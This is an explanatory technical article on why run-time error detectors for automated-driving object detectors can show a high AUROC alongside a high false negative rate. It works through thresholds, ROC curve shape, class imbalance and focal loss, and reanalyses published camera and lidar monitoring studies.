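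A high AUROC alone guarantees a low FNR only when the AUROC is almost perfect. To be sure that the FNR is at most 5% at an FPR of 5%, a developer would need an AUROC of at least 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9975.

The limits also narrow down the FPR when a paper doesn't report it. *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.81 and an FNR of 71% for one error detector on KITTI, so the detector's FPR can't have been above 27%.

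A detector can have both a high AUROC and a high false negative rate because its threshold is badly placed, its ROC curve has an unfavourable shape, or its training data contains few errors. Each cause needs a different remedy.

### A threshold in the wrong place

The simplest cause is a threshold that is too high, since moving it changes the FNR but not the AUROC.

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, measured this effect on 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. He trained several kinds of classifier and scored each at the usual threshold of 0.5. He then chose a new threshold on separate validation data and scored the same fitted model again. For logistic regression, the threshold fell to about 0.12 and F1 rose from 0.721 to 0.767, while the AUROC stayed at 0.973.

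A threshold that worked well when the engineer chose it can also become unsuitable if the scores shift. In the nine-frame example, a threshold of 0.55 gives an FNR of 25% and an FPR of 20%. Suppose every score is 0.1 lower at night. The AUROC stays at 0.80, as it did when the scores were squared. But the error frame that scored 0.6 now scores 0.5 and raises no alarm. The FPR stays at 20% while the FNR doubles to 50%, and someone who checked only the AUROC would miss the change.

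### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.85

The shape of the ROC curve matters even when the engineer has chosen the threshold carefully. For example, two hypothetical detectors, A and B, have the same AUROC but very different error rates.

Detector A recognises some kinds of error perfectly and others not at all. It ranks 70% of the error frames above every error-free frame, and its scores for the other 30% have the same distribution as its scores for error-free frames. A detector that compares camera and lidar might come close to this, because it would detect almost every object that only the camera missed but have no evidence of an object that both sensors missed. Error frames from the 70% always rank above error-free frames, and those from the 30% do so half the time, so the AUROC is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85.

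Detector B has some evidence about every error but is never sure. Its scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) for error-free frames and another, equally wide, for error frames. The two means are 1.466 standard deviations apart. Sameni gives the AUROC for two normal distributions as

AUROC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²) ),

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation for error-free frames, μ₁ and σ₁ are those for error frames, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. For detector B this is Φ(1.466 / √2) = Φ(1.037), or 0.85.

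Detector A has already caught the easy 70% of errors once its threshold is low enough to raise false alarms. It flags the remaining 30% at the same rate as error-free frames, so its FNR is 0.30 × (1 − FPR). For detector B, an FPR of 5% requires a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the error-free mean. This threshold is 0.179 standard deviations above the mean of the error frames, so the detector misses more than half of them.

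| FPR | FNR of detector A | FNR of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.7% | 81% |
| 5% | 28.5% | 57% |
| 10% | 27% | 43% |
| 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 50% | 15% | 7% |
| 83% | 5% | under 1% |

At an FPR of 5%, detector B misses twice as many errors as detector A, but it does better when the developer has to meet a strict limit on missed errors. Lowering the FNR to 5% raises the FPR to 57% for detector B and 83% for detector A, because detector A can only find the difficult errors by raising alarms nearly everywhere. Both FPRs are too high for use in a car.

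The two curves cross at an FPR of about 23%, so neither detector is better at every FPR. If one were, its precision would also be higher at every recall, according to Sameni. A larger AUROC identifies the better detector only if the curves do not cross, as *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) points out for medical tests. Two different curves with equal areas must cross, so when their AUROCs tie, the better detector always depends on the FPR.

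Detector B can also get much better or worse at a low FPR without any change in AUROC. Suppose the mean scores of the error frames and error-free frames are always far enough apart to keep the AUROC at 0.85. If the error frames' scores are spread twice as widely as those of the error-free frames, the FNR at an FPR of 5% is 37%, because many errors have very high scores. If they are spread half as widely, the FNR is 83%, because most errors score only moderately above the average error-free frame and below the highest-scoring error-free frames.

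Differences this large also occur in real data. In Musayev's fraud data, the random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) and the logistic regression both had an AUROC of 0.973. If at least 90% of the alarms had to be correct, the random forest could catch 82% of the fraud and the logistic regression 34%. Because so few payments are fraudulent, that requirement allows false alarms on less than 0.02% of legitimate ones, and this part of the curve adds almost nothing to the area under it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) plots a less extreme pair of curves with the same area. With the FPR limited to 10%, one classifier catches up to 80% of positives and the other up to 50%.

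### Training on few errors

A good object detector leaves few errors for an error detector to learn from. Yatbaz and colleagues report few error frames on KITTI, partly because the dataset is small and they had used most of it to train the object detector. An error detector trained on so few errors can give low scores to nearly all frames, including those with errors.

Many error detectors are neural networks trained to choose between two classes, "error" and "no error". They are usually trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which for each frame is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With enough data, the loss is lowest when the network's outputs equal the true probabilities of error. If errors are rare, most of these probabilities are low, so the outputs rarely reach an alarm threshold of 0.5. Musayev notes that mainstream software libraries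 use 0.5 by default.

The effect of the base rate follows from Bayes' theorem, which Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, write in this form:

log-odds of an error = log(*f*₁ / *f*₀) + log(π / (1 − π)).

Here *f*₁ / *f*₀ is how many times as common the observed evidence is among error frames as among error-free ones, and π is the base rate. The second term is the same for every frame, so a low base rate lowers all the log-odds equally and does not change the frames' ranking.

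Suppose detector B has a base rate of 6.5% and gives accurate probabilities. If *x* is the original score in standard deviations above the error-free mean, the first term is 1.466*x* − 1.075. The second term is log(0.065 / 0.935), or −2.666. Their sum is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5, when *x* = 2.55. Only 0.5% of error-free frames and 14% of error frames score that high, so the default threshold gives an FNR of about 86%.

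Giving both classes equal total weight in training removes the second term. The cut-off moves to *x* = 0.733, halfway between the two means, and both error rates become about 23%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 frames.

| | Default training, cut-off at 0.5 | Equal class weights, cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors (out of 65) | 56 | 15 |
| False alarms (out of 935) | 5 | 217 |
| All mistakes | 61 | 232 |
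| FNR | 86% | 23% |
| FPR | 0.5% | 23% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When the probabilities are accurate, the default cut-off of 0.5 gives the fewest total mistakes, here 61 rather than 232. But this total treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally serious, which they rarely are in driving.

If errors were more common, the same error detector would miss a smaller share of them but have a higher false positive rate. At a base rate of 80%, a cut-off of 0.5 would give an FNR of about 5% and an FPR of 58%. So a published FNR can be high simply because the object detector rarely failed on the training data, or low because it failed often.

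In credit scoring, this problem has led to an FNR of 100%. *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026) compares four standard models at their default settings on two sets of loan applicants. All four were 87 to 92% accurate on both sets, but on one set, three of them predicted no loan defaults.

Yatbaz and colleagues give a slightly different account of the problem. They warn that AUROC can be high on KITTI if the error detector correctly identifies the error-free frames, which are the majority. But AUROC does not depend on the class proportions, so a more likely explanation is that the ranking is good and the scores are too low for the threshold. (With few error frames in the test, chance can also move both numbers.)

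### Class weights and focal loss

Class weights correct the tilt during training by multiplying each frame's loss by a number that depends on its class. Yatbaz and colleagues use

weight of a class = number of training frames / (number of classes × number of frames in that class).

If 65 of 1,000 frames are error frames, each error frame gets a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 65) = 7.69 and each error-free frame gets a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 935) = 0.53. Each class then has a total weight of 500, and one error frame counts as much as 14.4 error-free frames.

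The weights multiply the odds of an error by the same 14.4. A frame with a true error probability of 6.5% gets an output of 50%, and one with 20% gets 78%. If a detector gives accurate probabilities, an engineer could get the same alarms without weights by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.065, the base rate. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) describes the base rate as the usual threshold when a developer adjusts the threshold instead of the class proportions.

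Class weights treat all frames of a class alike, whether the network finds them easy or hard. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced a loss that also takes difficulty into account. The problem there was in training object detectors, which have to examine a huge number of candidate locations that are mostly empty background. Each empty location adds little to the loss, but together they dominate it. The focal loss for one example is

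−α(1 − *p*)^γ log *p*,

where α is a class weight and γ determines how strongly the loss discounts easy examples. With γ = 0, only the class-weighted cross-entropy remains.

With γ = 2 and α = 1, an error-free frame that the network classifies correctly with *p* = 0.95 has a cross-entropy of 0.051, which the factor (1 − 0.95)² divides by 400. An error frame that the network misclassifies, with *p* = 0.1, has a cross-entropy of 2.30, which the factor (1 − 0.1)² lowers only to 1.87. One such error frame contributes as much to the loss as 45 of the easy frames without these factors, and as much as about 14,500 with them.

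According to *Equalized Focal Loss for Dense Long-Tailed Object Detection* (2022), a larger γ suits a stronger imbalance because most examples of the majority class are easy. This fits the settings that Yatbaz and colleagues chose when they tuned ten versions of their error detector on each dataset. On KITTI, eight versions worked best with γ = 5, the highest value they tried. On BDD100K, where errors were not scarce, three worked best with γ = 5 and seven with γ = 0.

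In theory, though, changing γ alone does not change which frames score above 0.5. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that a network which minimises the focal loss perfectly gives the highest output to the most probable class, whatever the value of γ. With two classes and equal α, an error frame whose true error probability is below 50% therefore still scores below 0.5. γ only changes how far below. At γ = 2, a frame with a true error probability of 20% would score about 0.37. Detector B would still miss 86% of errors at a cut-off of 0.5, and any correction would have to come from α.

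Real networks do not reach this ideal, so γ can still affect what they learn. Discounting easy frames concentrates training on the frames that the network gets wrong. This may improve the ranking as well as the cut-off, or it may make the network fit mislabelled frames, which also look hard. Testing is needed to find out which happens. Either way, the scores are no longer probabilities, although Charoenphakdee and colleagues give a formula that recovers the probabilities from an ideally trained network.

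### What a new threshold can repair

Changing the threshold fixes a high FNR caused by a badly placed threshold or by the bias that rare errors introduce. In both cases, the detector already ranks most error frames above most error-free ones, so the developer only has to accept more false alarms. For Detector B, a new threshold lowers the FNR from 86% to 23% without retraining.

Most of the evidence suggests that rebalancing the training data achieves little beyond what tuning the decision threshold does. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained medical risk models on ten datasets with 605,842 patients, after making the two classes equal in size. The AUROC fell by 0.002 when they duplicated rare cases, by 0.004 when they discarded common ones, and by 0.01 when they used SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. All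 three methods made the predicted risks less accurate. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, reaches the same view from several large comparisons and recommends only tuning the threshold to shift the balance between false negatives and false positives.

Some exceptions involve neural networks, so they matter for error detectors. Musayev compared tuned thresholds with and without SMOTE on 45 tasks, 30 of them synthetic. For small neural networks, tuning the threshold alone raised F1 by 0.035 on average, and tuning it with SMOTE raised F1 by 0.170. On the fraud data, gradient boosting had an AUROC of 0.791 with ordinary training and 0.972 with SMOTE. A threshold can't change AUROC, so the scarcity of fraud must have damaged the ranking. Guéneau and colleagues' proof that rebalancing preserves the ranking assumes accurate probabilities, and a network trained with only a few dozen examples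 of errors may produce very inaccurate ones.

*A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) argues that thresholds chosen after training are often unstable, even in fairly large samples, whereas class weights often make 0.5 a suitable cut-off. This is a reason to use weights when errors are scarce, but the FNR at 0.5 still needs to be checked, because equal weights correspond to one particular trade-off between missed errors and false alarms, which may not be right for the vehicle.

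Changing the threshold can't fix an unfavourable curve shape. If detector A has to keep its FPR at 5%, it misses 28.5% of errors, and catching each further percentage point of errors raises the FPR by 3.3 percentage points. Class weights don't help either. At a base rate of 6.5%, a frame outside the easy 70% of errors has an error probability of 2%. The weight of 14.4 raises this to 23%, which is still below the cut-off of 50%, so the FNR stays at 30%. A weight above 48 would push these frames over the cut-off, but all at once, so the detector would raise an alarm on every frame.

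Detector A needs evidence about the errors it can't distinguish, for example from another sensor or from training frames with more errors of that kind. Sameni notes that even a weak classifier can be useful in a combination if it does well on particular subgroups. Suppose the car runs both detectors and raises an alarm when detector A's score is above the whole error-free range or detector B's score exceeds its threshold for an FPR of 5%. If detector B does as well on the errors that detector A misses as on the others, the combination misses 0.30 × 0.57, or 17%, of errors at the same FPR of 5%. The gain will be smaller if both detectors fail on the same frames, for instance because fog obscures the camera's view and scatters the lidar pulses.

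## What published driving results show

### Pruned activations on camera images

The camera study by Yatbaz and colleagues is the clearest driving example of a high AUROC with a high false negative rate. Their error detector uses activations from the last layer of the object detector's backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. Earlier research on unfamiliar images suggested that raw activations contain detail that interferes with classification, so Yatbaz and colleagues set all but the largest 10 to 30% of the values to zero. One variant leaves the remaining values unchanged, and another scales them up. A small neural network then classifies the frame as "error" or "no error". The true label is "error" if the object detector's mean average precision on the frame is below 0.5. Mean average precision summarizes how well the detector's boxes match the annotated vehicles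 and people.

The first test used FCOS, an object detector that finds objects in a single pass over the image. Yatbaz and colleagues trained ten versions of the error detector on each dataset. The table below shows four of the versions with scaling. Its last column is derived from the limits that an operating point places on AUROC and is not in their paper.

| Dataset | Activations set to zero | AUROC | FNR | Possible FPR |
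|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 90% | 0.7994 | 33.0% | at most 61% |
| BDD100K | 80% | 0.7612 | 1.8% | at least 22% |
| KITTI | 90% | 0.8088 | 71.4% | at most 27% |
| KITTI | 80% | 0.4584 | 1.0% | at least 54% |

On each dataset, the detector with the higher AUROC misses far more errors. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the high-AUROC versions do better on error-free frames than on error frames, and that the last version in the table does the opposite.

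The limits support this for KITTI. In the first KITTI row, the detector raises no alarm on at least 73% of error-free frames but catches only 29% of errors. In the second, the detector catches nearly every error, but its low FNR comes from raising alarms on most frames. Its FPR is at least 1 − 0.4584 / (1 − 0.0102), or 54%. Its AUROC is below 0.5, so it ranks frames slightly worse than guessing would.

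The number of error frames can also be estimated from the FNRs. All ten KITTI values correspond to whole numbers of misses if the test set contained 98 error frames, or a multiple of 98. A count of 98 would be about 6.5% of the roughly 1,496 test images, and the two KITTI detectors in the table would then have missed 70 errors and one error. In a forerunner of the study, *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues put the KITTI ratio at ten error-free frames for every error frame, an imbalance of the same order.

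On BDD100K, AUROC and FNR are closer to unrelated than to rising together. Without scaling, the version with 75% of activations set to zero has an AUROC of 0.8103 and an FNR of 10.7%. The unscaled version with 85% set to zero has an AUROC only 0.0035 lower (0.8068), but its FNR is more than three times as high (35.2%). A high AUROC can also accompany a low FNR, as in the scaled version with 75% set to zero, which has an AUROC of 0.8021 and misses only 9.5% of errors.

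These two versions may simply be operating at different thresholds. If a ROC curve has no dents, it can't rise above a straight line that touches it at the operating point, and the limits tighten to

1 − (*f* + *m*) / 2 ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − 2*fm*,

where *f* is the FPR and *m* the FNR, and the upper limit applies when neither rate exceeds 50%. Under that assumption, the version that misses 10.7% of errors raises false alarms on at least 27% of error-free frames, and the version that misses 35.2% does so on at most 27%. So the first version catches more errors and raises at least about as many false alarms. The published figures can't show whether it would still be ahead if both had the same FPR.

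### Rankings that reverse

Yatbaz and colleagues then compared five kinds of evidence: pruned activations, raw activations, activations from several layers, summary statistics (the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each activation map), and handcrafted features such as the number of boxes and the variety of colours in the image. They used FCOS and Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The method with the highest AUROC did not have the lowest FNR in any of the four combinations of dataset and object detector.

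| Dataset and object detector | Highest AUROC | FNR of that method | Lowest FNR | AUROC of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, FCOS | 0.8365 (summary statistics) | 19.8% | 10.7% (pruned activations) | 0.8103 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.8250 (summary statistics) | 35.0% | 16.8% (pruned activations) | 0.7683 |
| KITTI, FCOS | 0.8409 (pruned activations) | 49.0% | 23.5% (handcrafted features) | 0.6049 |
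| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.8401 (summary statistics) | 43.0% | 34.6% (several layers) | 0.7406 |

In the second row, summary statistics have the better AUROC, but pruned activations have the better FNR, missing less than half as many errors. Yatbaz and colleagues choose pruned activations, arguing that missed errors matter most even if the vehicle interrupts its journey more often. Their main claim is that pruning cuts the share of missed errors on BDD100K by 9 to 17 percentage points.

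But the two detectors almost certainly have different FPRs. If their ROC curves have no dents, the summary-statistics detector raises false alarms on at most 25% of error-free frames, and the pruned-activations detector on at least 30%. Pruning may still be better at a low FNR, since the curves can cross. But the summary-statistics detector might match or beat it with a lower threshold, which its higher AUROC makes plausible. The study's F1 scores do not settle this because they are averages over both classes.

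For the KITTI comparison in the third row, Yatbaz and colleagues used the pruned version with the highest AUROC of the five they had tried without scaling, but it also had the highest FNR. If the test set had 98 error frames, this version missed 48, while one with an AUROC only 0.006 lower missed 40. The method with the lowest FNR in that row is no better a choice, because its AUROC of 0.6049 means that it catches errors mainly by raising many alarms. On BDD100K with the same object detector, it missed 97% of the errors. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the handcrafted features put most frames into one class.

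The results for YOLOv8, a fast and widely used object detector, are mixed. On BDD100K, pruned and raw activations have nearly the same AUROC (0.8176 and 0.8142), but the FNR is 32.6% for pruned activations and 23.2% for raw ones. On KITTI, pruned activations do best on every measure, with an AUROC of 0.9200 and an FNR of 8.3%. That AUROC is the highest in the study's comparisons between methods, but the general limits still allow an FPR of up to 97%. Even if the ROC curve has no dents, the FPR could be anywhere from 8% to 48%.

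The study's example scenes also suggest which errors go unnoticed. In one, FCOS and YOLOv8 both miss a distant person near objects they detect, and the error detector doesn't flag the frame. Yatbaz and colleagues think the many correct detections in the frame hide the effect of the miss on the activations. In another, Faster R-CNN misses a cyclist and two pedestrians, most of them in poor light, and the error detector again doesn't flag the frame. A few scenes can't establish a pattern, but if darkness both hides people from the object detector and weakens the traces the error detector relies on, the two models will tend to fail together.

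### Lidar results with both error rates

A lidar study by largely the same group, *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024), avoids the main gap in the camera study by reporting recall for both classes. Subtracting each recall from 100% gives the FNR and the FPR. The researchers monitored two object detectors, PointPillars on KITTI and CenterPoint on nuScenes. They counted a frame as an error frame if at least one annotated object had no closely overlapping predicted box. The error detectors used different inputs: the point cloud after initial processing, activations from the middle or last layer of the backbone, a combination of all three, or summary statistics.

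| Input | KITTI: AUROC | KITTI: FNR | KITTI: FPR | nuScenes: AUROC | nuScenes: FNR | nuScenes: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 0.600 | 5.9% | 85.2% | 0.732 | 7.8% | 73.9% |
| Processed point cloud | 0.842 | 24.8% | 22.4% | 0.920 | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 25.4% | 25.0% | 0.933 | 9.4% | 20.6% |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 19.0% | 37.3% | 0.892 | 14.2% | 28.8% |
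| Combination | 0.831 | 21.4% | 29.2% | 0.929 | 13.7% | 13.5% |

The detector based on summary statistics catches 94% of the errors on KITTI, the highest rate in that half of the table, but it also raises false alarms on 85% of error-free frames. A detector that raised alarms at random on 85% of frames would catch 85% of the errors, only nine percentage points fewer. The KITTI detectors in the camera study mostly showed the opposite pattern, favouring error-free frames. The stricter rule for errors may have contributed to this difference by making error frames more common, though Yatbaz and colleagues weighted the classes to counter any imbalance.

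On KITTI, the last layer misses fewer errors than the processed point cloud (19.0% against 24.8%), but its false alarm rate is 15 percentage points higher. AUROC and FNR again rank the two methods in opposite orders, and the false alarm rates explain why. Which method is preferable depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

The nuScenes results allow a fair comparison between the processed point cloud and the middle layer, because both have an FPR of 20.6%. At that rate the middle layer misses slightly fewer errors, and it also has the higher AUROC, so it is better on both metrics. The combination has a much lower FPR than either and a higher FNR. Yatbaz and colleagues prefer it because its performance on the two classes is balanced, and they conclude that it finds errors without unnecessary alerts. That conclusion is generous, because its FPR of 13.5% on nuScenes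 is more than one false alarm a second at ten frames a second, and its FPR on KITTI is 29.2%.

Plots of each error detector's confidence show that the detector using last-layer activations on KITTI had very high confidence in both its correct and incorrect decisions. Lowering its threshold slightly would catch few of the missed errors, because many of them have scores far below the current threshold. The middle-layer detector on nuScenes mostly had low confidence when it was wrong, so adjusting its threshold could help more.

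### Layer Feature Attention

Results for a newer camera method show how a missing FPR can change the interpretation of a whole table. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) presents Layer Feature Attention (LFA), an error detector that uses activations from all four stages of the object detector's backbone. It averages each activation map to a single number, and a small transformer learns how much weight to give each stage. The paper compares LFA with three methods, including LFR, which uses only the raw last-layer activations. A frame is an error frame if the object detector misses at least one annotated object.

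LFA has the highest AUROC in all four combinations of dataset and object detector. On BDD100K it also has the lowest FNR with both object detectors. On KITTI with DETR, a transformer-based object detector, LFA has a higher AUROC than LFR (0.9118 against 0.8908) but misses more errors (21.0% against 5.95%).

Keser and Knoll attribute the disagreement to DETR's accuracy. They say DETR makes so few mistakes on KITTI that the labels are highly imbalanced, and single-layer methods can then do well at one particular threshold. They add that the higher AUROC shows better separation at all operating points.

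Their F1 scores make it possible to test the explanation. They do not state which class F1 refers to, so the following is an inference that assumes it refers to error frames. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of caught errors, false alarms and missed errors. Dividing everything by the number of error frames and solving for the false alarms gives

false alarms per error frame = 2(1 − FNR) / F1 − 2 + FNR.

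LFR, with an F1 of 0.9517, raised 2 × 0.9405 / 0.9517 − 2 + 0.0595, or 0.036, false alarms per actual error. LFA, with an F1 of 0.8762, raised 2 × 0.79 / 0.8762 − 2 + 0.21, or 0.013. Both methods ran on the same frames, so LFR raised about 2.7 times as many false alarms as LFA. Some or all of the difference in missed errors may therefore come from LFR having a lower effective threshold.

The claim that error frames were few is inconsistent with the same figures. By the general limits, LFR's FPR must be at least 1 − 0.8908 / 0.9405, or 5.3%. If there were 0.036 false alarms per error frame, and these were at least 5.3% of the error-free frames, then there were at most 0.036 / 0.053, or 0.68, error-free frames per error frame. So at least 59% of the frames were error frames.

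The actual share of error frames was probably higher. KITTI's test portion has about 1,496 images in this study too, and the DETR results are consistent with 1,362 error frames (91%), of which LFR missed 81 and LFA missed 286. The FPR would then be about 37% for LFR and 13% for LFA. Other counts could also fit, but a large majority of error frames is plausible when one overlooked object is enough to make a frame count as an error. Keser and Knoll would still be right that the labels were imbalanced, but error-free frames would be the rare class.

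This analysis depends on the assumption about F1, which two findings support. First, F1 can't be an average over both classes, as it was in the 2024 camera study, because with an FNR of 5.95% and an FPR of at least 5.3%, that average could not exceed about 0.944, and the reported F1 is higher. Second, for Faster R-CNN on KITTI, all six published combinations of F1 and FNR correspond to whole numbers of missed errors and false alarms if there were 528 error frames, which would be unlikely if F1 were defined differently.

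The calculation can be repeated for the other combinations.

| Dataset and object detector | Method | AUROC | FNR | False alarms per 100 error frames (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | LFR | 0.8908 | 5.95% | 3.6 |
| | LFA | 0.9118 | 21.0% | 1.3 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | LFR | 0.7932 | 19.9% | 67 |
| | LFA | 0.8422 | 19.9% | 49 |
| BDD100K, DETR | LFR | 0.7744 | 33.3% | 5.4 |
| | LFA | 0.8045 | 13.2% | 10.9 |
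| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | LFR | 0.6973 | 4.2% | 43.0 |
| | LFA | 0.7161 | 3.1% | 43.8 |

The second pair is the best evidence for LFA. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, both methods miss the same share of errors, but LFA raises about a quarter fewer false alarms. The fourth pair is also close to a matched comparison, and LFA is slightly ahead. With DETR on BDD100K, LFA misses far fewer errors but raises twice as many false alarms, so its lead on both published metrics is less conclusive than it looks. The other KITTI comparison shows the reverse, with LFA missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms.

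The FNR of 3.1% in the last row should also be read alongside the FPR. With an AUROC of 0.7161, the FPR is at least 26% under the general limits and at least 54% if the ROC curve is concave, which is too high for a detector connected to the brakes.

A test of LFA's design has the same flaw. When Keser and Knoll replaced the learned weights with a plain average of the four stages, the FNR on KITTI with Faster R-CNN rose from 19.9% to 27.8%, and they concluded that the learned weights are essential for minimising missed errors. By the inferred counts, the full version missed 105 errors and raised 258 false alarms, while the plain average missed 147 and raised 180. The learned weights do appear to improve the ranking, since the AUROC was 0.842 with them and 0.820 with the plain average. But the full version's 42 fewer misses came with 78 more false alarms, and a lower threshold on the plain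 average would also have caught some of those errors.

AUROC can't show that a method has better separation at all operating points. The curves may cross, and each method has only one published operating point per test. On KITTI with DETR, LFA could be ahead of LFR at every FPR, or LFR could be ahead wherever the FNR has to be low. The results lack each method's FNR at a common FPR, which is also missing from the 2024 camera study.

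### Comparisons at a matched error rate

Fixing one error rate before comparing methods is not difficult, and two studies from 2026 do it. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, monitor YOLOv8 for missed people. Their error detector compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and treats disagreement as a sign of failure. They set each method's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation images. The test images come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so the results apply to driving only by analogy.

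At that threshold, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the error detector accepted, up from 64.3% over all images. The best rival method reached 69.1%. This comparison is fair and uses a realistic false-alarm rate, but it doesn't measure the error detector's FNR. If YOLOv8 overlooks one of 20 people in an accepted image, the error detector has missed an error, yet YOLOv8 still scores 95% on that image. The published AUROC of 0.929 doesn't determine the FNR either. At an FPR of 5%, it is consistent with an FNR from 9% to 65%, even if the ROC curve is concave.

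Zimmermann and colleagues also applied the unchanged threshold to drawings, tattoos and photographs taken in bad weather. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar perception, points out that scores can shift between conditions, so the false-alarm rate on these images may not be 5%. In the weather images, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

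The most complete comparison is in *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), a lidar study that tested whether an error detector does better when it sees the last few frames instead of one. The error detector reads five simple statistics of each activation map in CenterPoint as CenterPoint processes nuScenes recordings. A frame is an error frame if CenterPoint misses a road user in a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15%) were error frames.

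They trained a version that sees one frame and a version that sees four, and kept everything else the same. Three training runs with different random seeds gave these averages:

| | One frame | Four frames |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.686 | 0.704 |
| FNR at a threshold of 0.5 | 26.5% | 33.9% |
| FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| FPR when catching 80% of errors | 53.5% | 50.2% |
| FPR when catching 95% of errors | 81.8% | 75.9% |

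The first two rows repeat the reversal from the camera studies: the four-frame version has a higher AUROC but misses more errors. The third row suggests that this version merely raises alarms less readily, and the last two confirm it. When both versions catch the same share of errors, four frames give fewer false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues found that the four-frame version had the lowest FPR of all the configurations they compared at every target from 70% to 97% of errors caught. In this case AUROC, unlike the FNR at the default threshold, identified the better detector.

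The FNR at 0.5 also varied widely between training runs. For the four-frame version, the share of errors caught had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.003. Chance in training could therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the second row. The two camera studies report a single FNR for each method and no spread between runs, so some of their reversals may also be due to chance.

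However, changes in AUROC did not always predict changes in the FPR at a matched share of errors caught. In a separate test with activations from an additional layer, going from one frame to four raised AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692 but barely changed the FPR at 95% of errors caught (82.6% and 82.7%). Going to eight frames raised AUROC by only another 0.005 but cut that FPR to 77.4%. The improvement was in the part of the ROC curve where few errors are missed, which has little effect on the total area. Six and eight frames had the same AUROC of 0.697 and nearly the same FPR at 95% of errors caught, but at a threshold of 0.5 they missed 39% and 52% of errors, respectively.

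The matched figures also show that even the best version is far from practical use. To catch 95% of the errors in the test set, it raises about 3,870 false alarms along with 872 correct ones. Only 18% of the frames it flags contain an error, compared with 15% of all frames. A stricter threshold lowers the FPR to 24%, but the detector then misses half of the errors. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend it as a computationally light supplement to other evidence, not as an alarm on its own.

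## Which frames count as errors

AUROC and the FNR both depend on the rule that sorts frames into error frames and error-free frames. A different rule can change both numbers even if the error detector's scores stay the same. On the nine frames used earlier, the detector had an AUROC of 0.80, and a threshold of 0.55 gave an FNR of 25% and an FPR of 20%. A stricter rule might count one of the error-free frames as an error frame. If that frame has a score of 0.7, AUROC rises to 0.90, the FNR falls to 20% and the FPR falls to 0%. If it has a score of 0.2, AUROC falls to 0.65, the FNR rises to 40% and the FPR rises to 25%.

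### Mean average precision on one frame

In their 2024 camera study, Yatbaz and colleagues label frames by mean average precision (mAP). To calculate mAP, an evaluator first matches the predicted boxes to the annotated ones, usually by intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes have an IoU of 1. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with an annotated object of the same class reaches a set minimum, such as 0.5.

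The evaluator then goes through the boxes of one class from the most to the least confident. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give the average precision (AP) of a class as

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ,

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall of the object detector's boxes at the *n*-th confidence threshold. Suppose a frame has four annotated cars, and the boxes are, in order of confidence, correct, correct, wrong and correct. Each correct box raises recall by ¼, and the precision at those three boxes is 1, 1 and ¾. The AP is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4, or 0.69. The mAP is the mean of the APs of all classes.

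Yatbaz and colleagues merge all objects into two classes, vehicles and people, and count a frame as an error if its mAP is below 0.5. They chose this cut-off to allow some mistakes on small or distant objects, but it also allows mistakes on near ones. For example, a frame might have eight cars, one cyclist (whom the evaluator counts as a vehicle) and one pedestrian. If the object detector misses only the cyclist and adds no wrong boxes, the AP is 0.89 for vehicles and 1 for people, so the mAP is 0.94. The frame counts as error-free even if the cyclist is ten metres ahead of the automated car. When the AP for people is perfect, the mAP can't fall below 0.5 even if the object detector misses every vehicle.

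The label can also depend on an unimportant object. Suppose the object detector misses the only pedestrian in a frame with ten cars. If it finds all ten cars, the mAP is exactly 0.50, and the frame is labeled error-free. If it also misses one distant car, the mAP drops to 0.45, and the frame is labeled an error.

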